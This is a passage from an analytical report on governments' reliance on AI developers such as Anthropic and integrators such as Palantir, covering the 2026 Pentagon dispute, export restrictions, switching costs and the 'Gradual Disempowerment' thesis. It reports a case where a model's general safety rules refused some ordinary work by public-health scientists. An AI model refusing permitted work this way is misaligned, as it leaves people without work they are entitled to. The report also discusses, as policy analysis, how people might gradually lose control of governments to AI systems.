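Karp had a commercial reason to want the dispute over quickly, since Palantir's products relied partly on Claude. Palantir also turns away work it dislikes, as it did with Britain's digital identity scheme. But refusing to bid leaves a government free to hire somebody else, whereas a usage policy limits what it may do with a product it has bought. Karp was right that the American government would not accept such terms from Anthropic. But the government has not nationalised Anthropic, and it still wants the company's technology. In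 April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model good at finding security flaws, while the government's lawyers defended the claim that the company couldn't be trusted.

### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department also imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint reported that Anthropic then disabled both for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. American export rules can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as to customers abroad, which may be why the company didn't block only users in other countries. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

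Palantir's critics in Britain have worried that an American order could cut off a foreign public service. The June restrictions came close to that, although no government department is publicly known to have stopped work because of them. A British hospital that relied on one of the restricted models would have lost it without any decision by the hospital or the British government. Its contract with Anthropic could hardly have protected it, because a supplier has to obey the law of the country where it is based.

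Anthropic could switch off two commercial models for everyone, but it couldn't have shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems because of where they ran. A government that wants the same protection from a shutdown would need its own copy on its own computers, and enough leverage to persuade the developer and the US government to allow it. As far as is publicly known, Britain's agreements with the AI companies don't provide for this. Poland negotiated something similar for Maven, which suggests that a determined customer can ask for such terms.

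### Models that do the official's work

Palantir's software usually determines what an official sees first, and then the official decides what to do. A language model can also do part of the official's thinking, such as reading a 40-page file and recommending whether to grant an appeal. This makes it more important, and harder, to determine who sets the rules.

Suppose a benefits office has 200 caseworkers who each decide 500 appeals a year, and one of them is too hard on people with irregular wages. Her mistakes affect some of her 500 appeals, and a manager may notice that she rejects more appeals than her colleagues do. If the office instead uses a single model for all 100,000 appeals and the model has the same tendency, every applicant with irregular wages is at risk, and the manager no longer has other caseworkers' decisions to compare with the model's.

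A model can have this tendency without anyone at the developer having chosen it. An investigator asking why Palantir's software gave an address a high score could look for the person who set the weights. A model's habits come from training on enormous amounts of text, and the developer may not be able to explain a particular answer. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which gives little reassurance about the others. The rule-setting test is whether the company decides how officials treat the public. With a model, the company's product could determine that treatment without any person having decided it.

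An agency can still test for such habits by running old appeals through the model, changing one detail at a time, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic didn't supervise the tests. A benefits office would need its own engineers to do the same, or an independent body that tests models for many offices.

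Models can also refuse requests in cases that no one at the company has considered. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, a safety rule written for the general public prevented government scientists from using the tool for some of their work. There is no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result. The scientists could have done the work by other means, so the refusals inconvenienced them but did not give Anthropic a veto over it.

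The two courts disagreed about how much this control matters. Lin emphasised that a deployed model doesn't change and that the Pentagon can test and reject any replacement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the appeals court majority gave more weight to Anthropic's role in training the models and the possibility that it might alter a future one. Both descriptions are accurate. A government can protect itself from a bad new version by keeping the old one, but that protection weakens as rivals and enemies get better models.

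### How easily governments can change models

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. The federal personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The health department announced that it would switch Claude off, then told staff to identify what depended on it and look for alternatives. The NHS, by contrast, decided that four months was too short to replace Palantir.

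An assistant that drafts emails is easy to replace because another company's model can do much the same from the same instructions. Replacing a model is harder when an agency has built a larger system around it, because staff have to retest every step with the new one. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, but ETV Bharat still described the removal as continuing in its report on the September ruling, more than six months after the order. The lawsuits may account for some of the delay.

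Governments can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No company can switch off a copy that a government already has. The best open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, and many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which a defence ministry may not want to trust. A somewhat weaker model may be good enough for sorting documents or summarising case files, but an army would find it harder to accept intelligence tools that are weaker than an enemy's.

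Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and a few failed companies or mergers could leave governments with two or three developers to choose from, much as the Pentagon ended up with five large weapons makers. Having several suppliers also doesn't help if they all accept the same terms. If the other developers had agreed to any lawful use, ministers who wanted a model with a firm ban on domestic surveillance would have had one fewer company to buy from after February 2026.

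An agency can also find it hard to go back to using people, even if it can easily switch models. If the benefits office stops hiring caseworkers, it can replace Anthropic's model with Google's over a weekend, but it might no longer have staff who know how to decide appeals without a model. It would then depend on AI companies as a group, although competition among them would keep the price down.

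### Palantir's position between the government and the model developers

An integrator such as Palantir stands between the model's developer and the government, and the dispute affected its business too. Gioino described the loss of Claude as a direct threat to Palantir, which would have to rebuild parts of its platform around other models mid-contract. In March 2026, Karp said Palantir was still using Claude and would probably add other models.

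Palantir seems to have a stronger position in government work than Anthropic. Palantir holds the contracts, its software connects to the customer's data, and its staff know how the customer works. Anthropic needed Palantir's platform to reach classified systems in 2024, and couldn't see what the military did with Claude there. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer when Claude was banned, but Palantir lost only one component of its software. Palantir's US government revenue still grew 96% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, so any disruption was too small to show in its sales.

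The integrator can also affect the developer's relations with the government. Michael's evidence against Anthropic included a question that one of its executives had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. News reports identified the supplier as Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but the Pentagon still cited the question as a reason not to trust the company.

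Open-weight models strengthen Palantir further. In October 2025, Palantir agreed with the chipmaker Nvidia to build Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models into its platform. Palantir can run such a model for a customer without asking the developer's permission each time, and a later change in the developer's policies won't disable the copy. It can also bargain with Anthropic or OpenAI by pointing out that it has a substitute. This works only for tasks the open model does well enough.

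The developers have more leverage outside government. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about seven times Palantir's, and more than half of Anthropic's larger customers used its applications as well as its models. If Anthropic or OpenAI sold governments a complete product, it would need an integrator less. Better models may also make Palantir easier to replace. Much of the cost of leaving Palantir comes from remapping old databases and rewriting the programs that use them, and AI models are increasingly good at writing such programs. If they halved the cost of leaving, a disadvantage half as large would be enough to justify switching. No government has yet reported using AI models to leave Palantir.

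### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could, over the longer term, lose control of their governments and economies without any company seizing power or any AI system rebelling. States have served their citizens partly because they needed workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decisions, and these people could strike, desert or object. If AI systems do the work instead, a government can ignore more of its citizens and still function.

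The process would consist of small decisions that each make sense on their own. An agency replaces some of its caseworkers because a model is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Other agencies follow because they can't justify the extra cost of people, and an army replaces some of its staff because it fears falling behind an enemy. Companies that profit from AI then have more money for lobbying, and citizens who no longer earn wages have less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that changes in the economy, politics and culture could reinforce each other in this way until people could no longer reverse them.

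Palantir's record includes small examples of the first step. About 20 people using Maven reportedly matched the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000. A smaller staff means far fewer chances that someone will refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. Immigration software that finds addresses in minutes likewise removes the need for analysts who might have questioned the search. In both cases the people in charge of the government gain power first, and it is less clear that they would ever lose it to the machines.

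The main objection is that people would still have votes, property and the law. If AI systems do as people ask, citizens could use them to notice what was happening, organise against it and write better laws. Pensioners show that a group can have great political influence without doing much paid work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues can reply that giving each person an obedient assistant doesn't solve a problem caused by competition. A minister might understand that replacing officials with AI weakens democracy, and still do it because the alternative is higher taxes or a weaker army. And pensioners have their influence in countries where governments still need most other adults to work.

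Countries with large oil revenues offer some evidence, because their governments need less tax from their citizens. Many political scientists have found that such governments tend to be less democratic, though others dispute that oil is the cause. Norway has remained a healthy democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. By that comparison, how strong a country's courts, legislature and civil service are when AI arrives could matter more than which company supplies it.

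The events of 2026 partly support the objection, because they show that governments still control the AI companies. The US government excluded Anthropic from military work and temporarily switched off its newest models. But the public had little part in either decision. Congress had not voted on whether AI may be used for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and the argument was between a defense secretary and a chief executive.

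The argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues is hard to test because the harm would arrive slowly and each step might look like an improvement. An agency could at least measure its own reliance on models. Every month, it could ask trained staff to decide a random sample of cases without a model, record how long they take and how often they disagree with the model, and publish the results. If the staff became slower each year, or the agency could no longer find enough of them, it would know it was losing the ability to do the work itself.
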